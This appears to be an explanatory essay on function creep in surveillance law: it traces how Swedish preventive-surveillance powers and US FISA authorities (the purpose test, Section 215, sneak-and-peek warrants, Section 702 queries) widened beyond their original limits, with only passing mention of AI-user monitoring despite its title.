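# How safety justifications expand AI monitoring beyond its original purpose

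## Purpose limits, security exceptions and how to tell when they widen

Purpose limitation is the rule that an organisation that collects personal data for a stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. The rule is as old as data protection law, and the laws that contain it usually make exceptions to it for security or safety. Governments have relied on these exceptions for decades. Companies that run AI systems now give a similar justification for monitoring their users, saying they do it to prevent misuse. In both cases, monitoring starts with a limited aim that may widen over time.

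*Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) describes the two parts of the purpose limitation rule in European law. Purpose specification requires an organisation to state its purpose before it collects personal data. Compatible use forbids it to use the data for anything else, unless the new use is close enough to the original purpose or has its own legal basis, such as the person's consent. The rule aims to contain the risk that always comes with holding personal data.

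Few people want purpose limitation to be absolute. In *Åtgärder för att förhindra vissa särskilt allvarliga brott* (2006), a bill on surveillance to prevent serious crime, the Swedish government argued that no citizen can claim a right to be left alone in every situation. It cited a 1970 parliamentary committee, which had held that privacy rules need exceptions so that they do not harm the interests of other people and society. The difficulty is how far an exception reaches. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, notes that police and intelligence agencies have mandates broad enough to override purpose limitation in the name of national security, and that police may obtain data this way from bodies such as immigration services.

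State prescription databases in the United States are an everyday example. They began as a healthcare tool for prescribers. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes how pharmacy boards linked the databases nationally, state laws opened them to law enforcement, and many jurisdictions came to use them in criminal investigations. A detective may now read the same record that was already being made when a patient collected painkillers.

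### Function creep

Scholars call this kind of change function creep. Hundreds of publications use the term each year, but nobody had analysed it until *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defined it as a change to the "proper activity" of a system that processes data, when that change is "imperceptibly transformative" and for that reason open to dispute.

The definition assumes a baseline, because a system's "proper activity" is what it is supposed to do. A change is transformative if it alters the kind of system it is. Covering twice as many pharmacies only makes a prescription database larger, but letting detectives search it turns it into something else. The change is imperceptible if people take it for more of the same. That makes it contestable, because nobody had to defend a transformation that nobody acknowledged. In the longer abstract that The Living Library reprints as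 *The Concept of Function Creep*, Koops uses this point to distinguish creep from innovation. Innovation can transform a system just as much, but creep also worries people because the change went without the discussion it needed.

Open reform and rule-breaking can both look like creep. In open reform, a legislature announces that it wants to change a limit, hears the objections and votes. Rule-breaking, as when an official looks up a neighbour's prescriptions, is an abuse, but it leaves the limit where it was. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a design for identifying AI agents in China, also distinguishes creep from abuse. In its creep scenario, a tracing authority starts with serious crime and moves on to administrative infractions, civil disputes or routine surveillance, perhaps with proper legal process throughout. In its abuse scenario, an authority secretly trades identities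 with a platform. Requiring legal process does little against creep, because tracing expands whenever the law does.

Real cases are often mixed. Police gained access to prescription records through explicit state laws, so each step was public, whether or not anyone debated how the database's purpose was changing. "Widening" is a more useful word for such cases because it covers any growth of monitoring beyond its original limits, acknowledged or not.

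Kornweitz objects to Koops's definition on other grounds, arguing that calling creep a departure from a system's proper activity makes it sound like an exception, when algorithmic systems are built for reuse and change function all the time. Kornweitz also describes a case in which no data processing changed. When the World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, a data-analytics firm with ties to US intelligence, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retaliation from the Assad government, although Palantir had no access to personal data. The possibility of a new use was enough to put them at risk. The objection is a good one, and it makes a written baseline more important, because if a system has no inherent proper purpose, creep can be measured reliably only against the limit that somebody stated at the start.

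### Depth, scope and safeguards

Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes three axes along which surveillance grows, which can be used to measure whether it is widening.

Depth, or how much the monitoring reveals about a person, can increase even when the law does not change. In the 1960s, telephone metadata was a list of numbers dialled from a landline; today it can show where someone was from minute to minute. Yet Swedish legislators kept repeating, almost word for word, that metadata was much less sensitive than the content of calls, until rulings by the EU's Court of Justice forced them to stop.

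Scope is the range of people, groups and subjects that the monitoring may cover. Most arguments about creep are about scope.

Safeguards are the checks on the other two, such as a required level of suspicion, a court's approval or a ban on reusing the results. Naarttijärvi thinks they deserve closer attention because their removal tends to be technical and dull. He calls this removal a safeguard rollback and describes how it usually happens. A legislature grants a power with strict limits, an evaluation later finds the power less effective than hoped, and the limits are blamed.

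For any monitoring system, then, there are two things to ask. What was the original limit? And which axis moved?

### Sweden, from 1973 onwards

Sweden is a good test case because its original limit on preventive surveillance was narrow and its lawmakers wrote down their reasons. Preventive surveillance means wiretaps and similar measures that begin before anyone suspects a particular crime.

A 1973 act allowed it against foreigners whom the authorities believed to be members of a terrorist organisation but could not deport because they would be in danger at home. Tapping their phones required a court order. The act usually covered zero to three people a year. Parliament accepted this departure from normal legal standards only because it affected so few people, all of them already facing deportation.

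The limit stayed in place after the murder of prime minister Olof Palme in 1986. A parliamentary committee considered extending the act to Swedish citizens and to foreigners who were not under a deportation order, but refused in 1988 because the act's standard of evidence was already so low. "To make further exceptions is out of the question", it wrote. A second inquiry reached the same conclusion a year later, though it knew how frequent terrorist attacks had become.

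The 2007 act made the exception that these committees had ruled out. Under ordinary law, police could tap a phone only when investigating a specific crime with a reasonably suspected person. The Security Service gave the government an example of a call that nobody could listen to under this rule. Officers know that two people will use the call to settle the plan for a serious crime, but the plan is still too vague to justify an investigation. The new act let police intercept communications, open mail and film people if there was particular reason to assume that someone would commit one of a list of crimes, including terrorism, espionage and attacks meant to intimidate officials or journalists. The scope had widened from a handful of deportees to anyone in the country, but the safeguards were substantial. A court had to approve each measure, for a month at a time, with an independent lawyer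 present to protect the target's interests.

A further act in 2012 changed all three axes at once. It gave law enforcement agencies access to historical metadata, including the past location of a phone. It required no level of suspicion, only that the data would be of particular importance in preventing or detecting crimes that could bring two years in prison or more. The agencies approved their own requests. The government's reasons were largely practical, but it also argued that courts were less suited to the "citizen perspective" of intelligence work, an argument that Naarttijärvi treats with some sarcasm.

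The 2015 change weakened a safeguard. An evaluation had found the 2007 test hard to meet, because solid evidence of a future crime usually justified an ordinary investigation anyway. The new test required a "significant risk" that the person would engage in serious crime. If an organisation posed such a risk, the test was weaker still for anyone who belonged to it or acted in its support. In 2006 the government had answered its critics partly by promising that suspicion of a group alone would never be enough. It technically kept that promise, because the test still applies to an individual, but membership now made up much of the case against that person.

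In 2019 Sweden tightened one control on surveillance and loosened another. Prosecutors took over approving metadata requests, after the Court of Justice required a court or an independent authority to decide. Naarttijärvi doubts that prosecutors are independent enough but counts this as an improvement. The loosened control covers police access to signals intelligence from the cables that carry traffic in and out of Sweden. Police could originally receive reports from this collection but not direct it. In 2013 they gained the power to direct it, on condition that they received nothing about matters under criminal investigation. Sweden dropped that condition in 2019 because it would have cut off reports on a terrorist plot just when suspicion became strong enough to open a case. The weaker rule that replaced it bars police from using the information in criminal investigations.

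According to Naarttijärvi, once the first step had been taken, each reform was defended by pointing to an earlier one as proof that nothing exceptional was happening. The evidence is clearest for 2007. The government defended that year's act by referring to the existing rules on foreigners under deportation orders, which he calls cherry-picking, given what the 1980s committees had said about those rules. The bill partly supports him. It modelled the opening of mail on the aliens-control act of 1991, and it also listed seven European countries with preventive powers of their own. For 2012, the claim rests on his reading of the legislative papers up to 2013. The 2015 and 2019 reforms used precedent differently, taking the earlier law as a starting point and arguing that its safeguards got in the way. A more recent government bill, *Preventiva tvångsmedel för att förebygga och förhindra allvarliga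 brott* (2024), opens with the observation that police can "already today" use secret measures at several stages of their work. This may only be background, but it shows how ordinary the idea had become.

Naarttijärvi says the reforms may well be described as function creep, but the 2007 act hardly meets Koops's stricter definition, because people noticed it. The justice minister, Thomas Bodström, told Swedish radio that it was a new legal principle and a far-reaching proposal, as Flamman's *Bodström vi vill ha ny rättsprincip* reported. The Chancellor of Justice, the bar association and the journalists' union all opposed it. Parliament held the bill over for a constitutional waiting period. The parliamentary justice committee (Justitieutskottet) then considered it with related bills and 33 demands from members' motions, in *Vilande förslag om hemlig rumsavlyssning m.m*. A polemic of the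 time from the think tank Timbro called the trend "creeping", with hardly any criticism before the autumn of 2005, but it was describing the combined effect of several initiatives. The word seems to fit that combined effect better than the 2007 act, which was an open reform. It was easy to miss the sequence of reforms and the technical changes to safeguards that followed.

The expansion has continued. The 2007 act was temporary at first. The government's *Förlängning av lagen om hemlig rumsavlyssning* (2010) proposed keeping it until the end of 2012, and it is still in force. In October 2023 preventive measures became available against crimes such as serious weapons and drug offences, as the oversight board Säkerhets- och integritetsskyddsnämnden noted in *Hanteringen av hemliga tvångsmedel vid åklagarkammaren i Eskilstuna* (2024). House searches followed in September 2024, although the government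 had rejected that power in 2006 as a very far-reaching intrusion for which it saw too little need. Since October 2025 the measures may also target children under 15, although no child was subject to one that year.

The Swedish Prosecution Authority (Åklagarmyndigheten), in *Redovisning av användningen av vissa hemliga tvångsmedel under 2025* (2026), counts 66 people under preventive measures in 2023, 472 in 2024 and 698 in 2025. These figures are not directly comparable with the zero to three under the 1970s act, because the 2023 figure includes only three months of the wider law, the same person can appear more than once, and the Security Service reports separately. Even so, the authority says that use has probably exceeded what police and customs forecast.

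Swedish law has widened on all three axes since 1973, but that does not show that the 2023 reform was wrong. The reform responded to violent criminal networks, and Åklagarmyndigheten describes sixteen anonymised cases, chosen by police and customs, in which the measures helped. In one, police arrested a man who was reportedly supplying bombs to gangs. Another ended with the seizure of about 200 kilos of cocaine. A third began as a weapons inquiry and uncovered benefit fraud, which led another agency to stop its payments. That result was useful, but it is exactly the kind of reuse that purpose limitation exists to restrict. For preventive measures, the authority reports benefits only through such examples, so outsiders cannot work out how often the surveillance found nothing. Judging whether the reform was justified would require knowing what the surveillance prevented and what harm it did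 to people who had done nothing wrong.

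## How US foreign-intelligence law loosened its purpose test

Like Sweden's 1973 act, the main US law on surveillance of spies and terrorists began with a lower standard of evidence for a narrow group. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978 after learning that the government had spied on civil rights activists, anti-war protesters and political opponents, as Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told a Senate committee. The act created the FISA court, which sits in secret and normally hears only from the government. Before tapping a phone, the government had to show the court probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent, and that a foreign power or agent was using the phone or was about to. A senior official, typically the FBI director, also had to certify that "the purpose" of the surveillance was to obtain foreign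 intelligence.

An ordinary wiretap requires probable cause to believe that someone is committing a particular crime. For US citizens and permanent residents, FISA's standard was fairly close to this, because it defined an agent of a foreign power mostly by crimes such as sabotage and terrorism. The standard was lower for spying, where activity that "may involve" a crime was enough. Congress lowered it because an FBI agent may see a suspected spy hand something over without being able to tell what it is, and so be unable to show that a crime is taking place. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears FISA appeals, recounted this reasoning in *In re Sealed Case* (2002).

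FISA also gave the government other advantages over ordinary wiretap law. Orders against Americans could run for 90 days, compared with 30 for an ordinary wiretap. Most targets never learned of the surveillance, and those who faced trial could rarely read the application for it. Congress accepted these terms only for foreign intelligence. It added the purpose certification to stop officials from naming a foreign power as their target when they really wanted information about an individual for some other reason.

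### The wall

This left open whether the government could use FISA when it intended to prosecute a spy. Courts drew an answer from *United States v. Truong Dinh Hung*, a 1980 case about a wiretap that predated the act. The appeal judges held that the president could order surveillance without a warrant only while it was "primarily" for foreign intelligence, and they upheld the exclusion of evidence gathered after prosecutors had taken the lead. Several courts then applied a similar test to FISA. One ruled in 1991 that prosecutors could use FISA evidence at trial, but that investigating crime could not be the primary purpose of the surveillance. Another had declined in 1988 to distinguish so finely between criminal and intelligence investigations, reasoning that investigating international terrorism involves investigating crimes.

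The Justice Department adopted the primary-purpose test in the 1980s. Its 1995 rules allowed prosecutors to advise FBI intelligence officers on how to keep a prosecution possible, but not to direct or control their investigations. Officials came to read these rules so strictly that prosecutors could give hardly any useful advice. People called the resulting separation "the wall".

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2002) described how the wall worked. When an intelligence investigation overlapped with a criminal one, someone outside the criminal case, usually the chief lawyer of an FBI field office, read the raw intercepts and passed on only what might be evidence. In some of the largest cases, including the bombings of US embassies in Africa, the court did this screening itself, and prosecutors received nothing without its approval.

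The FBI did not always keep intelligence and criminal investigations separate, as the wall required. In September 2000 the government admitted to errors in some 75 applications connected with major terrorist attacks. FBI agents had concealed from the court that they were sharing intercepts with criminal investigators, and one certification wrongly stated that the target was not under criminal investigation. Six months later the government reported more cases, in which a single squad handled both the intelligence and criminal investigations and one supervisor did all the screening.

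The separation also hindered investigations. An FBI agent later told Congress that senior officials had blocked a criminal investigation of two of the future 11 September hijackers because they thought the FISA court's decisions ruled it out. "Someday someone will die", the agent had written to headquarters. The 9/11 Commission criticised the separation in its 2004 report, but put much of the blame on officials who had misunderstood the 1995 rules and applied them more widely than required. Goitein cites the commission's finding that the agencies had plenty of intelligence about the plot but failed to share or act on it.

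This strongly supports letting officials share information they already have. The case for changing the purpose test is less direct, though two official reviews before the attacks found that officials were reluctant to coordinate partly because they feared how courts would apply the test. Clearer rules might have been enough, but the department had been trying to clarify them since January 2000 without much success.

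### "A significant purpose"

Until October 2001, an official had to certify that foreign intelligence was "the purpose" of the surveillance. The Patriot Act changed this to "a significant purpose" (Congressional Research Service, 2005). The government had asked for "a purpose", which Congress thought too weak.

Goitein says that Congress passed the 341-page act a day after its introduction, before many members had time to read it. But senators had discussed this change two weeks earlier. Dianne Feinstein supported it, arguing that investigators often had two goals and should not have to decide which came first. Patrick Leahy called it "very problematic" but voted for the act. Russ Feingold, the only senator who voted against the act, warned that the government could now obtain a FISA order even if its main aim was a criminal case. By Koops's definition the change was hardly function creep,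 because the people making it knew what it would do.

In March 2002 the Justice Department rewrote its rules, in part to let prosecutors advise the FBI on when to start, continue or expand FISA surveillance. All seven judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refused to approve that part. They worried that prosecutors would tell the FBI when to use FISA, "perhaps when they lack probable cause" for an ordinary wiretap. They did not object to sharing information, which they had allowed in thousands of cases. They based their refusal on FISA's minimisation rules, which limit what the government may collect, keep and share about Americans. They expressly left open whether surveillance could have a mainly criminal purpose.

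The government appealed the judges' order, the first appeal under FISA. At the Court of Review's hearing, the government's lawyer said the order had perpetuated an "increasingly destructive barrier" to the use of FISA. Only the government was a party, although civil-liberties and defence lawyers' groups filed written arguments against the government's position.

In November 2002 the Court of Review reversed the decision, holding that the primary-purpose test had been a mistake from the start. The 1978 act counted evidence of spying or terrorism as foreign intelligence, and Congress had recognised that prosecuting a spy is one way to stop the spying. The judges added that the 2001 amendment ruled out the test anyway, because it required foreign intelligence to be only a significant purpose, which allowed another purpose to be primary. They also thought the old test was dangerous because it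 made courts guess when an investigation had turned criminal and penalised officials for working together. They admitted that there was "no definitive jurisprudential answer" on whether the new test was constitutional, but they found the surveillance reasonable given the threat and FISA's other safeguards.

Suppose the FBI applies to surveil an engineer and has probable cause to believe that the engineer is passing missile designs to a foreign intelligence service.

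| What the FBI wants from the wiretap | Primary-purpose test | Significant-purpose test |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to identify her handler, perhaps with a trial later | Passes | Passes |
| Mainly to convict her of spying, but also to identify her handler | Fails | Passes |
| Only to convict her of past spying | Fails | Fails |
| Mainly to convict her of unrelated tax fraud, but also to identify her handler | Fails | Fails |

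The new wording changes the result only when the government mainly wants a conviction for spying or terrorism but also has another use for the surveillance, which is probably common. The Court of Review held that a "realistic option" of dealing with the agent by means other than prosecution is enough, and conceded that excluding cases without one might make little practical difference. The FISA court must also judge the purpose by what senior officials certify, and may not look into who started the investigation.

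Whether the 2001 amendment widened surveillance depends on the baseline. If the Court of Review read the 1978 act correctly, the amendment added a limit by ruling out surveillance whose sole aim was prosecution. But courts and the Justice Department had applied a stricter test for most of two decades, and Congress believed it was relaxing that test. Compared with that earlier practice, the amendment weakened a safeguard, though it left the probable-cause requirement unchanged. The practical effect is hard to judge. The FISA court received 352 applications in 2024, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Activities of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts for 2024*, but the law requires that report to count the court's rulings, not the government's reasons for seeking the information.

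A bill before Congress would add a primary-purpose test to FISA, though not for these orders. Section 107 of the U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in March by Ron Wyden and three other senators, amends only the certification under Section 702, which lets agencies target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each one. An application to tap the engineer's phone would still have to meet the significant-purpose test. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, so the amendment would have no effect unless Congress revived the power. The bill would also extend Section 702 to 2030.

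### Phone records and the word "relevant"

The purpose test applied to surveillance of one target at a time. Section 215 of the Patriot Act led to a much larger expansion, which depended on how the word "relevant" was interpreted.

Before 2001, FISA let the FBI obtain records from a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car-rental firms, if it had specific facts suggesting that the customer was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 extended this to any "tangible things" from anyone and dropped the requirement about the customer. In 2006 Congress added an apparent safeguard by requiring the government to show reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant to an authorised investigation.

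The National Security Agency (NSA) was already collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under a secret presidential programme when the FISA court approved the collection under Section 215 in May 2006. The court's orders required phone companies to hand over, every day, records of all their customers' calls, showing which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The government argued that all the records were relevant because terrorists' calls were hidden among everyone else's, and analysts could find a known suspect's unknown contacts only by searching the whole collection.

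The court required analysts to have reasonable suspicion that a phone number was linked to a terrorist group before looking it up, but they could then follow its contacts for three steps. If each number had been in touch with 40 others, one search could take in more than 65,000 numbers. The court was now limiting how the records were used rather than their collection, so the government held records on people whom nobody suspected of anything. In principle the legal theory covered nearly every call in the country, although The Washington Post reported in 2014 that the NSA was collecting less than 30 per cent of call records because it had not kept up with the growth of mobile phones.

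The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when The Guardian published an order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In one case they had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Defenders of the programme pointed out that investigators could also use the records to establish quickly that a foreign plot had no contacts in the United States, but the board's majority did not think this justified the intrusion. The majority also concluded that the programme was unlawful, though two of the five members disagreed.

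In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, that Section 215 had never authorised the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The judges held that records had to be relevant to a particular investigation, and that a stockpile kept in case it became useful did not qualify. They did not decide whether the programme was constitutional. The USA Freedom Act, passed the next month, banned bulk collection under Section 215. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request them using a specific term, such as a phone number, and could follow contacts for only two steps. In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of records because it had received some that it had no right to, and it shut the system down the following year.

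Section 215 lapsed under its sunset clause in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on a renewal. The old rules for hotels, car-rental firms and similar businesses returned, but investigations begun before the lapse could still use the broader power. The U.S. Senate bill of 2026 contains a section that would end that exception. Most of the expansion was therefore reversed, but only after a leak had made it public.

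### Secret searches in drug cases

Section 213 of the Patriot Act dealt with ordinary search warrants. It lets federal agents search a place in secret and tell the owner later, normally within 30 days, though a judge can allow longer. Some courts had approved such delays before 2001. The section applies to all federal offences, as Techdirt noted in *FBI's Use Of 'Sneak And Peek' Warrants Still Steadily Increasing*. By October 2003, the Justice Department had acknowledged using it in nonviolent cases unrelated to terrorism.

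Congress later required yearly figures, beginning with the 2007 fiscal year. The table combines requests for new warrants with requests to extend the delay. The figures for 2010 to 2013 come from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that tallied the official reports. Reason's *'Sneak and Peek' Warrants Intended for Terrorism Mostly Used in Drug Cases* quotes that tally. The later figures come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' reports for 2017, 2020, 2022 and 2023.

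| Fiscal year | Requests | Drug cases | Terrorism cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,970 | 3,034 (76%) | 37 |
| 2011 | 6,775 | 5,093 (75%) | 31 |
| 2013 | 11,129 | 9,401 (84%) | 51 |
| 2017 | 22,085 | 78% | Not in summary |
| 2020 | 31,116 | 71% of new warrants | Not in summary |
| 2022 | 28,409 | 71% of new warrants | Not in summary |
| 2023 | 26,315 | 72% of new warrants | Not in summary |

Terrorism accounted for less than one per cent of requests in each of the three years for which there is a figure. The summaries of the later reports list only the three most common types of crime, and terrorism is never among them.

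EFF contrasted the 2013 total with 47 searches between September 2001 and April 2003. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *Why the EFF -- and then others -- probably misunderstood the numbers*, disputed EFF's reading. The comparison is loose. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the 2013 total includes 4,649 requests for extensions, which leaves 6,480 for new warrants. Judges must also report the crime and the length of the delay but not what the agents searched, so the figures don't show how many warrants led to a secret entry into a home. Requests for new warrants still tripled between 2013 and 2020, to 19,478, before falling to 16,987 in 2023.

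Section 213 covered drug cases from the day it passed, so this counterterrorism power did not, strictly speaking, spread to them, although people often cite these numbers as proof that it did. The numbers do show that the everyday use of a power may have little to do with the emergency that led Congress to grant it. Anyone who expected secret searches to be used only against terrorism was relying on the circumstances in which the act passed, because its text contained no such limit.

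## How data collected under Section 702 gained new uses

Congress added Section 702 to FISA in 2008. Unlike Section 213, it allows agencies to target only foreigners abroad, and only to obtain foreign intelligence. For years, though, the FBI also searched the resulting data for information about Americans, sometimes just to find evidence of a crime. This did not require Congress to relax the targeting rules, because the searches came after the data was collected. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but surveillance continues under its rules.

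### From a foreign target to an American's name

Each year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the FISA court one or more certifications. Each certification names a category of intelligence the government wants, such as counterterrorism. With each certification, they submit rules for choosing targets, handling information the surveillance picks up about Americans, and searching the data. The court can approve the certifications and rules for up to a year, but it does not approve individual targets, as it does for an ordinary FISA wiretap.

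The government then sends directives to US companies that carry or store communications, and the companies must help. NSA or FBI staff pick a target, who must be a foreigner they reasonably believe to be abroad and likely to have or receive foreign intelligence. They collect the messages linked to an identifier that the target uses, such as an email address. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 two years earlier. By comparison, orders that require probable cause covered about 606 targets in 2025.

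The government may not target Americans under Section 702, but some of its targets communicate with Americans. If a machine-parts dealer in Ohio emails a target in Turkey, the government receives the dealer's messages too. Officials call this incidental collection. The messages go into government databases before anyone has judged whether they contain foreign intelligence. The NSA, the CIA, the National Counterterrorism Center and the FBI all receive data in this raw form. The FBI may receive data only on targets relevant to one of its own full national security investigations, so its share is the smallest of those ODNI has quantified. In 2025, that share covered about 3 per cent of targets, or roughly 10,600.

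In the last step, the query, an FBI employee enters the dealer's name, phone number or email address, and the system returns any matching messages. No judge approves the search, but according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), the employee must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design it to avoid bringing up much else.

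The purpose of the data can change when the government queries it. The government could collect the dealer's emails without a warrant because it was targeting somebody else. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that it would have needed a warrant or an individual FISA order if it had wanted the dealer's emails from the start. ODNI correctly stresses that a query collects nothing new and only helps analysts review data the government already holds lawfully, but purpose limitation applies to that data too.

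Some searches of Section 702 data depart further from its original purpose than others. Checking whether a foreign spy has recruited an American is still foreign-intelligence work, although the focus has shifted from the foreigner to the American. Until 2024, the FBI could also search the data solely for evidence of a crime, which changed the purpose as well as the focus.

Courts disagree about whether the Constitution allows the government to query Section 702 data without a warrant. In 2019, a federal appeals court held that a query is a separate event from the original collection under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. In December 2024, a trial judge in the same case ruled that such queries need a warrant or a recognised exception. Brookings notes that the FISA court has rejected that argument.

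### Counting the queries

The public had no figures for FBI queries about Americans until 2022. Reuters' *FBI searches of data collected without a warrant nearly triples last year* (2022) reported nearly 3.4 million queries in the year to November 2021, up from 1.3 million the year before. About 1.9 million came from investigations of foreign attempts to hack critical infrastructure, such as power plants.

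ODNI (2023) then changed the FBI's counting method to bring it closer to other agencies' methods. The new method counts each search term once, however often the FBI uses it. In the table, the 2021 figure comes from The Record and the others from ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026).

| Year to November | Terms about Americans | What changed at the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | From the summer, searches left out Section 702 data unless the user asked for them |
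| 2022 | 119,383 | Searches about politicians and other sensitive subjects needed senior approval |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Repeated careless violations brought escalating penalties |
| 2024 | 5,518 | From April, the law required approval for every query about an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | The FBI switched off a search tool whose use it had not counted |

These are counts of search terms, not people, so the dealer's name, passport number and three email addresses would count as five. The official category of "US persons" also includes permanent residents and many US companies. If only one term in a batch of 50 relates to a US person, the FBI counts all 50.

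Even so, the number fell sharply, mostly before the 2024 law. It dropped by 96 per cent between 2021 and 2022, after the FBI changed a default setting in its software. The new default does not account for the whole drop, because the hacking investigations had inflated the 2021 figure.

By contrast, other agencies' queries increased. The CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center together reported using 3,755 query terms about Americans in 2023 and 7,724 in 2025, when their total was slightly higher than the FBI's. ODNI attributes such changes to mission needs.

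Since January 2025 the FBI has had to count two kinds of query about Americans separately. In 2025, 3,934 query terms concerned someone under FBI investigation, and 786 were used mainly to protect the person they concerned, such as a possible victim of foreign hackers. Only about 28 per cent of the year's queries returned any data.

### Searches that broke the rules

Starting around 2016, Justice Department lawyers who audit the FBI's queries found a growing number that broke the rules, according to the department's Office of the Inspector General. Many FBI staff misunderstood the test for when a query was allowed. Some ran "batch jobs", which search for many terms at once on a single justification, for instance to vet a whole group of people for damaging information. In 2018 the FISA court held that the FBI's query rules, as its staff applied them, did not meet the requirements of Section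 702 or the Fourth Amendment.

The FBI began to require written reasons for searches, but the violations continued. The department's reports from 2020 and 2021 included searches for people arrested in connection with the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the Capitol breach of 6 January 2021, and members of Congress. Batch searches covered more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. In these cases the FBI lacked specific facts suggesting that the Section 702 data would contain foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

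Other violations were accidents. FBI systems searched Section 702 data by default, so someone who forgot to opt out could search Americans' private messages without knowing it. Witnesses told the inspector general that the FBI had designed the systems this way so that staff would not miss a threat. This default, justified on safety grounds, widened the use of the data without any change in the law.

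One safeguard seems to have had no practical effect. In 2018 Congress required the FBI to obtain a court order before reading the results of certain queries made solely to find evidence of a crime. By September 2021 the FBI had never asked for one, although the Justice Department had reported several violations of the requirement. The department also reported that the FBI had made no crime-only queries about Americans in a three-month period, a claim the court said "strains credulity".

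Most of this was plain rule-breaking, but the court also found the FBI's reading of the query test "unreasonably lenient". When an agency misreads a rule this way for years, it searches more freely than the rule allows, and outsiders can find out only if somebody audits the searches.

Compliance has since improved. According to ODNI, 98.9 per cent of audited queries followed the rules, and the inspector general found that most of the remaining violations were slips such as typing errors. But the inspector general reviewed only the first year after the 2024 law, relied on the department's lawyers to judge which queries complied, and declined to conclude that the problem was over.

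### The filter tool

The official totals leave out searches made with a filter in the FBI's main system. The filter let staff select a foreign target's phone number or email address, see a list of the people in contact with it, and read the messages of anyone on the list. An agent could find the Ohio dealer's emails by picking a name from the list instead of typing it.

The FBI did not treat using the filter as a query, so it neither counted these searches nor submitted them for audit. Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter in August 2024. According to Just Security, they spent several months working out whether using it amounted to a query, and the FBI disabled it only in early 2025. The lawyers acknowledged that staff had probably not obtained the required approvals or written down their reasons for the searches. They told the FISA court that they lacked the historical data to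 check whether the searches were justified.

CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) describes the dispute over how much this matters. Goitein said the searches clearly met the legal definition of a query. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, accepted that the figures were uncertain but cited reports suggesting that most of the searches would have complied anyway, because they drew on a search that already did. He may be right about most of them, but a good reason to read a foreign target's messages does not always justify singling out one American who wrote to him.

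The FISA court reportedly agreed with critics about the definition when it recertified the programme in 2026, and the administration planned to appeal. The FBI's figures for 2024 and 2025 are therefore minimums. It is also unclear how long the filter had been in use, so comparisons with earlier years are less certain.

### What the 2024 law widened and narrowed

In April 2024, Congress renewed Section 702 for two years through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The Senate passed the act 60 to 34, Newsday reported. An amendment that would have required a warrant for queries about Americans failed in the House by one vote. The act widened the programme in some ways and narrowed it in others.

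| Change | Axis | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| More kinds of company must assist | Scope | Wider |
| International drug trafficking counts as foreign intelligence | Scope | Wider |
| Agencies may run queries to vet foreign travellers | Scope | Wider |
| The FBI may not search only for evidence of a crime, with two exceptions | Scope | Narrower |
| Every FBI query about an American needs approval, written reasons and an audit | Safeguards | Stronger |
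| The law expires after two years (the 2018 renewal ran for nearly six) | Safeguards | Stronger |

None of these provisions directly changed the depth of the surveillance. The new protections mostly concern FBI searches for information about Americans, while the expansion first affects foreigners and the companies that must assist.

The new definition of a provider covers "any other service provider" with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. Critics warned that it could reach coffee shops and landlords. The act exempts businesses that serve primarily as food outlets, homes, hotels or community facilities, which weakens the coffee-shop example, but an office landlord is not obviously exempt. The change was reportedly meant for data centres, and the Biden administration said it would use the provision only for the kind of business that had prompted it.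 CyberScoop reports that the Trump administration has made no such promise, and that a senator's attempt to clarify the text never became law.

The drug provision expanded the definition of foreign intelligence to include the international production, distribution and financing of drugs such as opioids and cocaine. The government then applied for a separate drug certification. The FISA court refused it in February 2025 because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not spell out the stricter test for information about Americans, which must be necessary to the intelligence purpose and not merely related to it. The agencies rewrote the rules, and the court approved the certification in April. Only the NSA and the CIA may use the raw data for their own analysis. The programme was widened openly, with a vote in Congress, a court review and reporting by ODNI. Congress had defended it mainly as a protection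 against attacks and foreign spying, but it now also covers part of the drug trade.

Less is public about traveller vetting. The Congressional Research Service says only that Section 702 allowed queries to vet foreigners seeking to travel to the United States. Most applicants have given nobody a reason to suspect them. Justice Department lawyers had earlier reported the FBI for vetting groups of people on a common justification, without specific facts about each person.

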